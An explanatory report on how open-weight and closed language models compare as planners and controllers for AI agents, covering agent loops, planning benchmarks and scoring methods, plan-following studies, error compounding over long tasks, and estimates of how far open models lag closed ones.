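# Open-weight and closed language models as agent controllers: the planning gap and what it means for safe deployment

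## What an agent controller does and what open weights change

An AI agent is a computer system that works toward a goal over many steps, with little or no human help between them. Its central part is a language model, a program that has learned from large amounts of text to continue whatever text it receives. A language model by itself only produces text, but it becomes an agent when ordinary software around it runs some of that text as commands and feeds the results back. Suppose a user wants to know why a website is slow. The model writes a command that opens the server's logs, the software runs it and adds the logs to the model's input, and the model writes the next command.

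An agent's controller is the language model that breaks the goal into steps, assigns them and checks the results. Some engineers call it an orchestrator. A worker carries out a step, and may be a simple tool, such as a web search, or another model with its own skill. The scaffold is the software that runs the tool calls, keeps the notes and returns the results. Controllers differ in ability and in who can hold a copy. A company can keep its model on its own servers and sell access to it, or it can publish the model's weights, the numbers that training produced, for anyone to download and run.

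### The agent loop

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle inside Codex, OpenAI's agent for writing software. The scaffold, which Bolin calls the harness, first assembles a prompt containing the user's request, standing instructions, a note on the folder in which the agent is working and a list of the tools the model may call. The model replies with either a message to the user or a request for a tool call, such as listing the files in a folder. If the model requests a tool call, the scaffold carries it out, adds the output to the end of the prompt and sends the whole prompt back to the model. The cycle ends when the model replies with a message to the user.

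Codex gives the model a tool for recording its plan as a task list. The plan is just text, and the model can call the tool again after any result to revise it, for example when a command fails or a file contains something unexpected.

Every request includes the whole history of the task, so the prompt gets longer with each step, but a model can process only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. Bolin notes that an agent might make hundreds of tool calls in response to one message and exceed this limit. When the history passes a set length, Codex replaces it with a shorter version. On a long task, the controller therefore works partly from a condensed account of its earlier steps, and it loses any omitted details unless it looks them up again.

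The scaffold also sets limits. Codex tells the model which folders it may change and when it must ask the user before running a command. But Codex confines only its own command-line tool, so tools that the user connects from elsewhere have to enforce their own restrictions.

Codex sends its prompts to a configurable address, so it works with any model behind a compatible service, according to InfoQ's *OpenAI Begins Article Series on Codex CLI Internals* (2026). A user can therefore change the controller and keep the scaffold. A fair comparison of two controllers also requires keeping the scaffold the same, because if both change, nobody can tell which one caused a difference in the results.

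### HuggingGPT, an early controller

*HuggingGPT* (Shen, Song and colleagues, 2023), an influential early design, separated planning from doing more sharply. It used ChatGPT as a "controller" for the models on Hugging Face, a website where developers share trained models. ChatGPT handled only text at that time, while Hugging Face held models that could recognise objects, draw pictures or speak, most of them good at one thing. HuggingGPT connected ChatGPT to these models in four stages.

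In the first step, task planning, ChatGPT received the user's request, a list of permitted task types and a few worked examples, and had to return a list of tasks in a fixed format. Each task had a name, an identifier, the identifiers of any tasks it depended on, and its arguments, meaning the text, image, sound or video to work on. The plan below, one of the worked examples in the prompt, detects the pose of a person in an existing image, e3.jpg, and then draws a new image from that pose.

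| Task | Identifier | Depends on | Arguments |
|---|---|---|---|
| pose-detection | 0 | -1 (no other task) | image: e3.jpg |
| pose-text-to-image | 1 | 0 | text: "a girl reading a book"; image: `<resource>-0` |

The image argument of task 1 is a placeholder that refers to the output of task 0, because the pose has not been detected yet at planning time.

In the next stage, model selection, HuggingGPT found models of the right type for each task, ranked them by number of downloads and gave ChatGPT the descriptions of the top few. ChatGPT chose one and gave a reason. In the execution stage, the software ran the chosen models, replacing each placeholder with the real output once it was available and running independent tasks at the same time. In the last stage, response generation, ChatGPT received the plan, the chosen models and their outputs and wrote an answer for the user. In one demonstration,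 a user asked for a pose, a new image based on it and a spoken description, and ChatGPT turned the request into six tasks in a workable order.

The problem with the design is that ChatGPT wrote the whole plan before any worker ran, and no later stage could send a poor result back for replanning. Shen and colleagues acknowledged that they could not guarantee a feasible plan, and that a reply in the wrong format could break the program.

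Other researchers were already building agents as loops in which a model repeatedly decides and acts. *From Language to Action*, a review of 108 papers by Chowa, Alvi and colleagues (2025), lists ReAct and Reflexion among the early systems that used a single model this way. According to the review, these single agents often struggled in changing environments where they had to track events while managing outside memory and tools. Researchers responded by building systems of several agents, each with its own role.

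### How present agents differ

Current agents replan after each result and keep working for hours or days. *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*, from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, describes one of the company's own tests, in which the model had to build a simulated human body that could walk. Over 167 missions and 420 independent reviews, the figure went from collapsing within seconds to walking for 11.2 seconds. When changes to the reward, the score used to train the figure, failed to improve its arm movement, the model stopped adjusting the reward and ran separate tests of how the simulator behaved. HuggingGPT had no stage at which it could have revised its approach in this way. Because Moonshot chose the example, it is evidence that such revisions happen but gives little indication of how often.

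Controllers now also direct other agents. *Claude Code Swarms* (Osmani, 2026) describes a feature of Anthropic's coding agent that lets a lead agent assign work to several others, which each run their own loop and research, debug and build in parallel. *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* (Carlini) describes how 16 agents wrote a compiler, a program that turns source code into machine instructions. The project took nearly 2,000 sessions and $20,000 in model fees, and produced a 100,000-line compiler that could build the core of the Linux operating system for three types of processor.

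Agents working in a team have to coordinate, which a single agent loop does not. Anthropic's Frontier Red Team reports that coordination gets much harder when agents depend on one another, as they do in large software projects where the parts keep changing.

A mathematics project shows how much then depends on the scaffold. In August 2026 Anthropic had dozens of Claude agents write out a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, and they finished in 11 days. According to Anthropic's technical account, the agents wrote the intermediate statements, checked one another's and proved them, while people occasionally commented on priorities. In earlier attempts, the agents had lost track of the state of the project and stopped working together effectively. The successful run used a scaffold that kept a graph of theorem statements and the links between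 them, which the agents consulted to decide what to prove next. The graph recorded dependencies, as the "depends on" column of HuggingGPT's table does, but for some 30,000 theorems, and the scaffold kept it up to date as the work went on.

### Closed, open-weight and open-source models

People can use a closed model only through a service that its developer controls, so an agent that runs on one has to call that service at every step. When Codex runs on an OpenAI model, it sends OpenAI the task history, including the contents of any file the agent has opened, each time the model has to decide what to do next. Some of the model's reasoning comes back encrypted. The user's machine stores it and returns it with the next request, and OpenAI's servers decrypt it.

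Anyone can download an open-weight model's parameters, run the controller on their own or rented machines, and train it further. In announcing its open-weight model Ergo, Amazon (2026) names control as the attraction, since customers can run the model on their own hardware or adapt it with their own data. That control also means the developer cannot withdraw a downloaded copy or see what its owner does with it.

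Many people use open-weight models through a service, as they do closed models, instead of downloading them. Moonshot offered Kimi K3.1 Pro on its own site in October 2026, and TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reported the release of the weights in early November. Until the weights were released, the model was in practice closed.

The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, has a separate definition for AI that requires more than open weights. Developers must release the parameters, the complete code used to train and run the system, and enough detail about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. They must also let users use, study, modify and share the system for any purpose. The same requirements apply to developers who release only weights and call them open source.

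Hardly any well-known model meets the Open Source Initiative's definition of open source AI. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) looked at sixteen notable open releases and found that none came with the data recipe the definition asks for. The ten points Mozilla prints beside this finding belong to the older definition for software, but the data requirement is in the AI definition. Outside that group, Mozilla describes one exception, a Swiss public consortium that released weights, data and training code together. According to the Open Source Initiative's *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions*, the research models Pythia and OLMo were among those that passed when volunteers tried out the definition, while Llama 2, Grok and Mixtral failed.

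Half of the ten most-used models in Mozilla's report carry a licence that the Open Source Initiative approves, but the Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* (2026) warns that this does not mean they meet its definition of open source AI.

Some critics think the definition is too lax because it lets developers describe data they cannot legally share, instead of requiring them to publish all of it. The Initiative answers that a stricter rule would limit open-source AI to the few fields where all the data can be public, excluding fields such as medicine. Most open-weight models don't meet even the laxer standard, which is a practical problem for anyone choosing a controller. Users can change how a model behaves by modifying its weights, but without a description of the training data, they cannot tell what the model learned from or whether the data included tasks from a public test.

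*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) ranks Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 first among closed models in early December 2026. It ranks Kimi K3.1 Pro first among open-weight models, about three months behind, and Amazon's Ergo first among U.S. open-weight models.

### Two comparisons that people confuse

Some open-weight models are small enough to run on a personal computer, but others are far too large. Local Model Watch's *「Agentic-LongLive-Planner-Qwen3-8B」テキスト生成モデル* (2026) lists an 8-billion-parameter planning model that needs 24 gigabytes of graphics memory, as much as one high-end consumer card holds. Ergo has 1.1 trillion parameters, according to Slashdot's *Amazon Releases Its First Open-Weight Model 'Ergo'* (2026), and Moonshot puts Kimi K3.1 Pro in the 3-trillion class. At two bytes per parameter, a common precision, 8 billion parameters take up 16 gigabytes of memory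 and 3 trillion take up 6,000 gigabytes.

A model's name is no guide to its size. *Thinking Machines Ships Inkling 2 Mini* (Faisal, 2026) describes an open-weight model that has 26 billion parameters and runs on a laptop. Its sibling, Inkling 2 Small, has 594 billion. From here on, "small model" means one with up to about 10 billion parameters, whatever its maker calls it.

Closed models also come in different sizes, though their developers seldom publish them. Google (2026) reports that teams of agents using Gemini 3.7 Flash, a model from its faster and cheaper line, solved open problems in mathematics and computer science by working for hours or days.

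Comparing a small model with a large one is therefore different from comparing an open model with a closed one, but it is easy to do both at once without noticing. Shen and colleagues did so in 2023, when they compared the planning of two open 7-billion-parameter models with that of GPT-3.5, a closed descendant of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. GPT-3.5 won clearly, and they presented this as a lead over open-source models, though size or training could account for much of it.

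Publishing a model's weights does not change its ability. Kimi K3.1 Pro planned as well the day after Moonshot published its weights as it had the day before. When open models trail closed ones of similar size, the cause must lie in what their developers spend on training, what data they have, and when they choose to release. Having too few parameters, by contrast, limits the model itself, whatever its licence.

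In Mozilla's figures for September 2026, the best open-weight model scored three points below the closed leader on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several tests. The best model able to run on a single graphics processor scored twenty-three points below the leader. The index covers much besides planning, so these numbers do not apply directly to controllers. Still, a buyer who insisted on running the controller on one graphics processor gave up far more capability than one who could pay for the machines to run the largest open-weight models.

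## How to test whether a model can plan

A tester can score a controller on its plans or its outcomes. A plan score compares the model's written plan with a reference plan that an expert or a stronger model wrote for the same request. For an outcome score, the tester lets the model act and checks whether it reached the goal, regardless of what it wrote in the plan. The two scores can differ, so an open-weight model may appear to plan as well as a closed one on one score but not on the other.

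*Large Language Models for Planning* (Cao, Men and colleagues, 2025) defines a planning problem by the possible states of the world, the available actions, the effect of each action, a starting state and a set of goal states. A plan is any sequence of actions that leads from the start to a goal. Most problems have several such sequences and a reference plan is only one of them, so a plan score can be low for a plan that would have worked. An outcome score avoids this problem but doesn't show why an attempt failed. The controller may have planned badly, or planned well and made a mistake carrying out the plan, or a worker may have returned a wrong result.

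Cao and colleagues also distinguish open-loop planning, in which the model writes the whole sequence of actions from the starting state, from closed-loop planning, in which it picks each action after seeing the results of earlier ones. HuggingGPT's planning was open-loop, so a plan score measured all of it. For present agents, a plan score does not measure anything they decide after the opening plan.

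### Scoring a short plan by hand

Suppose a user wants a new picture that copies the pose of a person in a photograph, plus a spoken caption. The reference plan has four tasks, in this order: pose-detection, pose-text-to-image, image-to-text, text-to-speech. A model returns three tasks: pose-text-to-image, pose-detection, object-detection.

Precision is the share of the model's tasks that appear in the reference plan. Two of the three do, so precision is 2/3, or 0.67. Recall is the share of the reference tasks that appear in the model's plan, here 2/4, or 0.50. F1 combines the two:

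F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2 × 0.67 × 0.50 / 1.17 = 0.57

F1 stays close to the lower of precision and recall. A model therefore cannot get a high F1 by listing every available task, which gives high recall but low precision, or by naming only one safe task, which gives high precision but low recall.

None of these three measures accounts for order. The model's plan puts drawing the picture before finding the pose, so it would fail at the first task. Swapping the two tasks would fix that but leave F1 at 0.57. Edit distance, which does respond to order, is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one list into the other. Here it is three, because pose-detection must be inserted at the front and the last two tasks replaced with image-to-text and text-to-speech. Dividing by the length of the longer plan, a common way to normalise,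 gives 0.75, where 0 is a perfect match. After the swap, the plan would need two edits and score 0.50.

Edit distance can also be too strict. If a plan labels a photograph and counts the objects in it, the order doesn't matter because neither task depends on the other, but reversing them still counts as two edits. If only task names are compared, all four measures also give a perfect score to a plan that runs the right tasks on the wrong photograph.

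Many plans are written in free text instead of names from a fixed list. For these, testers usually use another language model to judge whether each step matches one in the reference plan. This handles differences in wording, but the judging model makes mistakes, and it may score plans higher when they resemble what it would have written.

### The comparisons of 2023

Shen and colleagues used these measures to compare GPT-3.5 with two open models, Alpaca-7B and Vicuna-7B. They sorted requests into three types. A single request needs one task, a sequential request needs a chain of tasks, and a graph request needs tasks with branching dependencies. They scored only the task names, using reference plans that GPT-4 had written. For graph requests, they also had GPT-4 judge whether each plan was correct.

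| Request type | Measure | Alpaca-7B | Vicuna-7B | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single | Accuracy (%) | 6.48 | 23.86 | 52.62 |
| Single | F1 (%) | 4.88 | 29.44 | 54.45 |
| Sequential | Edit distance (lower is better) | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.54 |
| Sequential | F1 (%) | 22.80 | 22.89 | 51.92 |
| Graph | Plans GPT-4 judged correct (%) | 13.14 | 19.17 | 50.48 |
| Graph | F1 (%) | 20.59 | 18.66 | 51.91 |

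GPT-3.5 led on every measure. GPT-4 wrote the reference plans, which could have favoured a model from the same company, so it helps that Shen and colleagues also had experts write plans for 46 complex requests. GPT-3.5 kept its lead there, but its F1 on graph requests was only 16.45, compared with 7.84 for Vicuna-7B and 49.28 for GPT-4. The ranking stayed the same with the new requests and reference plans, although the scores changed a lot.

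Scores also depended on the prompt. When its worked examples covered ten types of task instead of two, GPT-3.5's F1 on sequential requests rose from 32 to 47, and GPT-4's from 55 to 61. A prompt with examples of only a few task types can therefore exaggerate the gap between two models.

People also judged how the models handled 130 requests from start to finish, this time with 13-billion-parameter versions of the open models. They rated 78% of GPT-3.5's plans rational, compared with 58% of Vicuna-13B's. The gap was much wider in the share of requests resolved, which was 63% for GPT-3.5 and 16% for Vicuna-13B. Even with a sound plan, a model could fail by making a mistake in choosing the workers or writing the answer.

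Other researchers scored only outcomes. *AgentBench* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2023) tested 27 models in eight environments, with tasks such as typing commands into a real operating system, querying databases, shopping on a simulated website and doing household chores in a text game. The team divided each score by the average of all the models, so 1.0 meant average performance. Closed models averaged 2.15 and open ones 0.51. None of the open models had more than 70 billion parameters, because the team lacked the computing power to run larger ones. The team also recorded how each run ended, for example with a reply in the wrong format, an impossible action or no turns left, which provides some of the diagnostic information missing from the scores.

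*SmartPlay* (Wu, Tang and colleagues, 2023) tested models on six games, with human performance set at 1.0. The clearest test of planning was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks between three rods without ever placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With three disks, two versions of GPT-4 scored 0.83 and 0.90, while three open 13-billion-parameter models scored between 0.07 and 0.37. On Crafter, a survival game with many goals at once, GPT-4 scored about 0.3 and the open models 0.04 or less. The closed models Claude and Bard scored only 0.05 and 0.04 on Crafter, so only GPT-4 had a substantial lead over the open models there.

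Wu and colleagues found that every model could give the solution to the Tower of Hanoi from the starting position, but most failed a few moves in, once the disks were spread over all three rods. They suspected that the standard solution is common in training text and the intermediate positions are rare. If so, scoring plans from the starting position would have counted recitation as planning.

These results are out of date, and none of the models tested is still a sensible choice of controller, but the weaknesses of the methods persist.

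### Whole plans and next steps

*From Atomic to Agentic* (Kuang, Li and colleagues, 2026) splits planning into three tests, all on mathematics problems. In capability planning, the model names the skills that a problem requires, such as calculation or spatial perception, and receives an F1 score. In solution planning, it writes a complete ordered plan, and a strong language model judges the plan's logic and its coverage of the reference. In next-step planning, the model sees a solution that breaks off 20%, 50% or 80% of the way through and must give the next step. Its score is the average of one mark for naming the right skill and another for how closely its sub-goal matches the reference in meaning.

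The reference solutions came from an agent that planned, acted and checked its work. The team kept 17.3% of them after filtering. They then tested eight open-weight models and three closed ones. The table lists the closed models and four of the open ones.

| Model | Weights | Capability planning (F1) | Solution planning | Next-step planning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | Closed | 74.0 | 85.1 | 41.0 |
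| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Closed | 78.8 | 84.0 | 49.4 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Closed | 72.9 | 66.2 | 34.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Open | 52.1 | 76.1 | 46.3 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | Open | 64.1 | 44.3 | 46.1 |
| Qwen3-32B | Open | 41.5 | 40.2 | 36.3 |
| GLM-4.7 | Open | 56.0 | 8.3 | 29.0 |

Kuang and colleagues write that several strong open models did about as well as closed ones on whole plans, but their results support this only for DeepSeek-V3.2. It beat Gemini 3 Pro and came within nine points of the other two closed models. The next open model, Llama 4 Maverick, scored more than thirty points lower than DeepSeek-V3.2.

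Six of the eleven models scored lower on choosing the next step than on writing whole plans, and five scored higher, which contradicts the paper's claim that nearly all models dropped sharply. Even the drops are hard to interpret, because whole plans were marked by a judge and single steps were given a similarity score, and the two use different scales.

Comparing models within one test is safer than comparing them across tests. Every closed model beat every open one at naming the skills a problem needs. The closed models' lead nearly disappeared on next steps, where DeepSeek-V3.2 and Llama 4 Maverick both beat GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro and trailed Claude Sonnet 4.5 by about three points. No model reached 50, but this may be partly because a valid step scores badly if it differs from the reference.

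GLM-4.7 and Gemini 3 Pro both scored 95.7% on AIME 2025, a hard mathematics competition, but GLM-4.7 scored only 8.3 on whole plans. Kuang and colleagues observed that models with strong final answers often jump to the answer instead of setting out the steps. A model with a very low plan score may therefore be able to solve the problem but not write the plan in the requested form. That is still a defect in a controller, whose workers need steps to carry out, but it is probably easier to train away than an inability to plan.

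### One planning ability or two

Such uneven results might just mean that some planning questions are harder than others. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*, argue that they reflect two separate abilities. They used 1,040 questions about puzzles with formal rules, so that a program could check every answer. Some questions concern the next move, such as whether an action is possible now or what state will follow it. Others concern everything that could happen: whether a given state can ever arise, or which facts must become true at some point in every successful plan. (If the goal is to get through a locked door and only one key opens it, every plan includes a moment when the agent holds that key.)

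The team analysed the answers with item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates the ability of each test-taker and the difficulty of each question from the pattern of right and wrong answers. Two abilities explained the pattern better than one, and the best balance of fit and simplicity came from multiplying them:

P(correct) = σ(θ₁ − b₁) × σ(θ₂ − b₂)

Here θ₁ and θ₂ are the language model's two abilities, b₁ and b₂ are the question's difficulty on each, and σ turns the difference between each ability and the matching difficulty into a probability between 0 and 1. Because the formula multiplies the two probabilities, strength in one ability cannot make up for weakness in the other. A model with a 90% chance on the first part and a 20% chance on the second answers correctly 18% of the time. Raising the first chance to 99% raises the total only to about 20%.

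Larger models, and models that reasoned at length before answering, were better at judging the next move but not much better at the second ability. Huang and colleagues also gave the models files in which to list the states they had visited and the dead ends they had met. Seven of the eight models that could use these files did no better overall than with ordinary step-by-step reasoning. All the models were open-weight and had at most 27 billion parameters, so it is unclear whether the largest models, open or closed, have the same weakness. Among models of this size, a better average on a planning test may come entirely from better judgement of the next move.

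### Research plans, where many answers are good

In *ADRA-Bank*, Guo, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested planning on academic research questions, which leave much more room for answers to differ than mathematics and puzzles do. They turned each of 200 papers from ten fields into a research question. Experts then wrote a reference plan for each question, with five to ten sub-tasks that followed the paper's own structure, from motivation through methods to conclusions. A language model compared every sub-task in the tested model's plan with every sub-task in the reference.

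The best closed model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, reached an F1 of 28.34, and the other four closed models in the main comparison scored between 24 and 26.5. Gemini's recall was 26%, so its plans covered roughly a quarter of the steps the experts had listed. Guo and colleagues conclude that planning is a major bottleneck for research agents. But one paper's outline is a narrow standard for an open research question, and two competent scientists might well score poorly against each other's plans. Guo and colleagues say they preferred a clear, repeatable test to one that recognises every valid way of working.

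They also scored the finished reports. When Gemini's research agent worked from its own plan and sources, its reports agreed with about 60% of the experts' true-or-false statements about the paper. When Gemini 2.5 Pro received the experts' plan and the right sources, the figure was 78%. Both the plan and the sources changed, so the test cannot show how much of the gain came from the plan.

ADRA-Bank is a poor guide to the current gap between open and closed models. Its open-weight models came from the 2024 Llama and Qwen Instruct families, which later open models have surpassed.

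### Whether agents follow the plans they write

A good plan is of little use if the agent doesn't follow it. Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, ran three open-weight models, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Qwen3.6-35B and Gemma-4-26B, on household tasks in a text game, two web-browsing tests and repairs to real software. Each model wrote a plan, then worked in an ordinary ReAct loop, choosing one action at a time. The plan stayed in the prompt, but the scaffold did not force the model to follow it. A program then checked whether the agent had carried out the planned steps in order, allowing for extra actions in between.

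On three of the four tests, the agents kept to their plans in 12–45% of runs, depending on the model. On the fourth, a browsing test called WebArena, they did so in 42–68% of runs. Agents kept to longer plans less often. On the household tasks, they kept to 37–50% of plans with four or five steps, 5–21% of those with six or seven, and almost none of the longer ones. The percentages are rough because it is hard to judge whether an action counts as a given step. Two people who checked a sample of 100 runs agreed only a little better than chance (0.35 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), and the program agreed with them about as well.

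A closed-loop controller should change course when a result is unexpected, so leaving a plan is not always a mistake. The small effect of the written plan is more informative. DeepSeek-V4 completed 44% of the household tasks without a plan and 48% with one. On software repairs, it completed 38% without a plan and 36% with one.

Success rose when the scaffold imposed structure. In one version, a lead agent split the task into sub-goals and gave them to workers, and DeepSeek-V4 completed 84% of the household tasks and 44% of the repairs. In another, the agent wrote several plans, tried each one and let a judge pick the best attempt, which raised the household figure to 92%. Some of that gain came from having several tries. But when Oota and colleagues gave the ordinary loop three tries and the same judge, it still scored 12 to 38 points lower on the household tasks, depending on the model.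 Gains this large are a reason to use the same scaffold when comparing controllers.

The study also compared plan scores with outcomes. A language model graded each household plan from 0 to 3, and the grades barely predicted success, with no correlation stronger than 0.18 (1 would be perfect). DeepSeek-V4's plans averaged 2.84 in the ordinary loop, which succeeded 48% of the time, but only 2.53 in the version with several attempts, which succeeded about 91% of the time. Most of the averages fell between 2.4 and 2.9, a range so narrow that any correlation would be hard to detect. Even so, the results are strong evidence against choosing a controller by its plan score alone. All three models were open-weight, so the study provides no evidence on whether closed models follow their plans more closely.

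### The arithmetic of long tasks

Small differences in per-step accuracy can lead to large differences in success on long tasks. Suppose a controller gets each step right with probability p, independently of the other steps, and any error makes the task fail. Its chance of completing t steps is then p^t. A controller with 95% accuracy per step would complete a 20-step task 36% of the time (0.95²⁰), while one with 99% accuracy would complete it 82% of the time.

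Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn the formula round to find the length of task at which success falls to a chosen level s:

H = ln(s) / ln(p)

| Success per step | Success over 20 steps | Steps at which success falls to one half |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 36% | 14 |
| 99% | 82% | 69 |
| 99.9% | 98% | 693 |

Between 99% and 99.9% the gain per step is less than one percentage point, which a short test would hardly register, yet the length of task that the controller can manage grows tenfold. Two controllers can thus look equal on short tasks and be far apart on long ones. (The time horizon, a common measure of agents, is a halfway point of the same kind, but in hours of skilled human work.)

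The formula assumes that the controller never recovers from an error. Suppose instead that it makes an error on 5% of steps but repairs four out of five errors. The rate of lasting errors is then 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.01, the same as if it got 99% of steps right. Its success rate over 20 steps rises from 36% to 82%, even though it makes errors as often as before.

Catching an error and repairing it are separate skills, and a controller's recovery rate is the product of its success rates at each. To recover from four errors in five, a controller could catch 90% of them and repair 89% of those. If it caught half and repaired a third of those, it would recover from only one in six, and its success over 20 steps would be 43%, barely better than with no recovery. False alarms also reduce success. If the controller that recovers from four errors in five also spoils one correct step in a hundred by "repairing"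 it, its success over 20 steps drops from 82% to 67%.

Kuang and colleagues also tested these skills, and the models did poorly. When asked whether a worked solution was correct, a yes-or-no question, the eleven models were right between 44% and 57% of the time. The open-weight model DeepSeek-V3.2 was best at locating the first error, finding the right step 54% of the time, compared with 51% for GPT-5.2. When the models had to propose a repair, no overall score exceeded 35 out of 100. However, the models had only the text of the solution, whereas a coding agent can run its program and read the error message, which makes many mistakes much easier to catch. A controller's recovery rate therefore depends partly on the tests and tools its scaffold provides.

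The assumption that steps are independent also fails, and Sinha and colleagues showed one way it does. They gave models a list of five-letter words with a number for each. At every turn the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The task required no planning, because the words told the model what to do. Most models were almost perfect on the first step, but even the best in this experiment, Qwen3-32B, completed 15 turns without an error in fewer than half of its attempts. A model can therefore fail a long task even when it is given a perfect plan, and an outcome score would not distinguish this failure from bad planning.

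The researchers then altered the record of earlier turns. With only correct answers in the record, accuracy at turn 100 was still lower than at the start, which suggests that long inputs alone reduce accuracy. Adding wrong answers that appeared to be the models' own lowered accuracy further, and the more wrong answers there were, the further it fell. Larger models were no less prone to this effect, but models that reasoned before answering were largely unaffected. Reasoning also let models carry out many more steps in a single turn. DeepSeek-V3 failed to complete even four without it, while its reasoning counterpart, DeepSeek-R1, managed more than 100.

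A working agent's errors can affect its environment as well as its record of the task. *LLM agents security duality* (2026), a survey, describes how an early mistake changes the state in which the agent makes later decisions, so that its next step relies on a wrong note or a badly edited file. It adds that an agent's reflection on its own work can entrench an early error instead of removing it. In such cases, p^t overestimates the chance of success because p falls as the task goes on.

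The formula can also underestimate success, because tasks differ in difficulty. A controller that never errs on half of its tasks and gets 90% of steps right on the other half averages 95% per step, which suggests 36% success over 20 steps. It would actually complete all of the easy tasks and 12% of the hard ones, or 56% overall. Because a per-step success rate from short tests can lead to estimates that are too high or too low, anyone who needs a controller for 200-step jobs has to test it on jobs of that length, with the scaffold it will use.

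## How to measure how far open models lag

Raschka uses the simplest measure of lag, which is the number of days between the first date a publicly available closed model reached a given score and the date an open-weight model that matches it had its weights released. Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights came out on November 4, 2026, with a score of 337 on the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, which puts models from different years on one scale. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 64 days earlier, so the lag at release was 64 days. No better open model had appeared by December 3, so the lag had grown to 93 days.

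The dates are easy to check, but the scores depend on which tests the researchers choose and how they combine the results. Estimates of the lag for 2026 range from about six weeks to ten months.

### CAISI's rating scale

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body that tests AI models, combines scores with item response theory, the method that Huang and colleagues used to separate two planning abilities. In evaluating the open-weight model DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI (2026) used the simplest version, with one ability per model and one difficulty per task:

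p = σ(θ − δ)

Here p is the chance of success, θ is the model's ability, δ is the task's difficulty, and σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ), as in Huang and colleagues' formula. A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty succeeds half the time. CAISI estimated the abilities and difficulties together from the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks, giving equal weight to cyber security, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics.

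It then converted the abilities to a scale like chess ratings, where a 400-point lead multiplies the odds of success by ten. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored 999 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1260. On a task that DeepSeek V4 Pro completes half the time, its odds are 1 to 1. Opus 4.6 is 199 points higher, so its odds are 10^(199/400) = 3.1 to 1, or a 76% chance. GPT-5.5 is 460 points higher than DeepSeek V4 Pro, so its odds are 10^(460/400) = 14.1 to 1, or a 93% chance.

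The same ratings produce very different gaps on easier and harder tasks:

| Difficulty of the task | DeepSeek V4 Pro (800) | Opus 4.6 (999) | GPT-5.5 (1260) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 95% | 98% | 99.6% |
| 800 | 50% | 76% | 93% |
| 1260 | 7% | 18% | 50% |

On the easy task, all three models look about equally good. Roughly the same thing happened on CAISI's three mathematics tests, where DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 96% or 97% and GPT-5.5 scored between 96% and 100%. A test that every leading model has nearly solved cannot show a lag, even if the lag is large on harder work.

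CAISI concluded that DeepSeek V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which had come out eight months earlier. In DeepSeek's own results, the model was level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were about two months old. The main difference was the choice of tests. CAISI had committed to its tests in advance, so it could not have picked them for their results, but they may still have suited some models better than others.

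A single rating per model also hides how much the gap varies by subject. DeepSeek V4 Pro beat Opus 4.6 on all three mathematics tests and on one of the two science tests. It trailed by 5 and 16 points on the two software tests, by 14 on a cyber test and by 17 on abstract reasoning. A company choosing a controller for software work can expect a larger gap than the overall rating indicates, because the rating weights mathematics as heavily as software engineering.

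CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June, had the overall ability of GPT-5.2 from December 2025, a lag of six months. The earlier figure of eight months is not directly comparable, because the newer results left out abstract reasoning, one of DeepSeek V4 Pro's weakest areas, and added a new cyber test. CAISI compares Chinese models with American ones, which worked as a comparison of open and closed models only because the best Chinese models had open weights and the best American ones did not.

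### Estimates from six weeks to ten months

Epoch AI, a research institute, publishes a similar rating called the Epoch Capabilities Index. It also places models and benchmarks on one scale, but it estimates each benchmark's slope as well as its difficulty, because some benchmarks separate models of similar ability more sharply than others. By this index, the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026.

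The individual scores are less certain than that average suggests. Kimi K2.6, the highest-scoring open-weight model in Epoch's data for April 2026, scored 151.6, with an interval from 148.4 to 159.3. That interval includes the scores of both GPT-5 (150.0) and GPT-5.5 (158.2), which were released more than eight months apart. The models' intervals have much the same shape, so some of the uncertainty probably affects all the scores in the same direction. The order of the models is therefore likely to be more certain than their scores.

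The two best-known indexes can also give different lags for the same model. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026), a blog post, compared Kimi K3 with earlier closed models the day after Moonshot announced it in July 2026. It found a lag of about 1.5 months on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index and 4.4 to 5.3 months on a preliminary version of Epoch's index. Agent tasks and short coding problems make up 58% of the Artificial Analysis index. Epoch's index includes FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems on which Kimi K3 trailed GPT-5.2 Pro, which was then seven months old.

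Dborin (2026), who works at a company that serves AI models, showed in *Prediction* how much a forecast can depend on the choice of index. A straight line fitted to the monthly lag on the Intelligence Index reached zero on December 3, 2026, but the average lag over 18 separate tests had stayed flat at just under five months. The lag in coding had fallen from 15 months to one or two, while on most of the other tests it had grown somewhat. Dborin offered the December date as a joke about extrapolation, and on that day Raschka measured a lag of 93 days.

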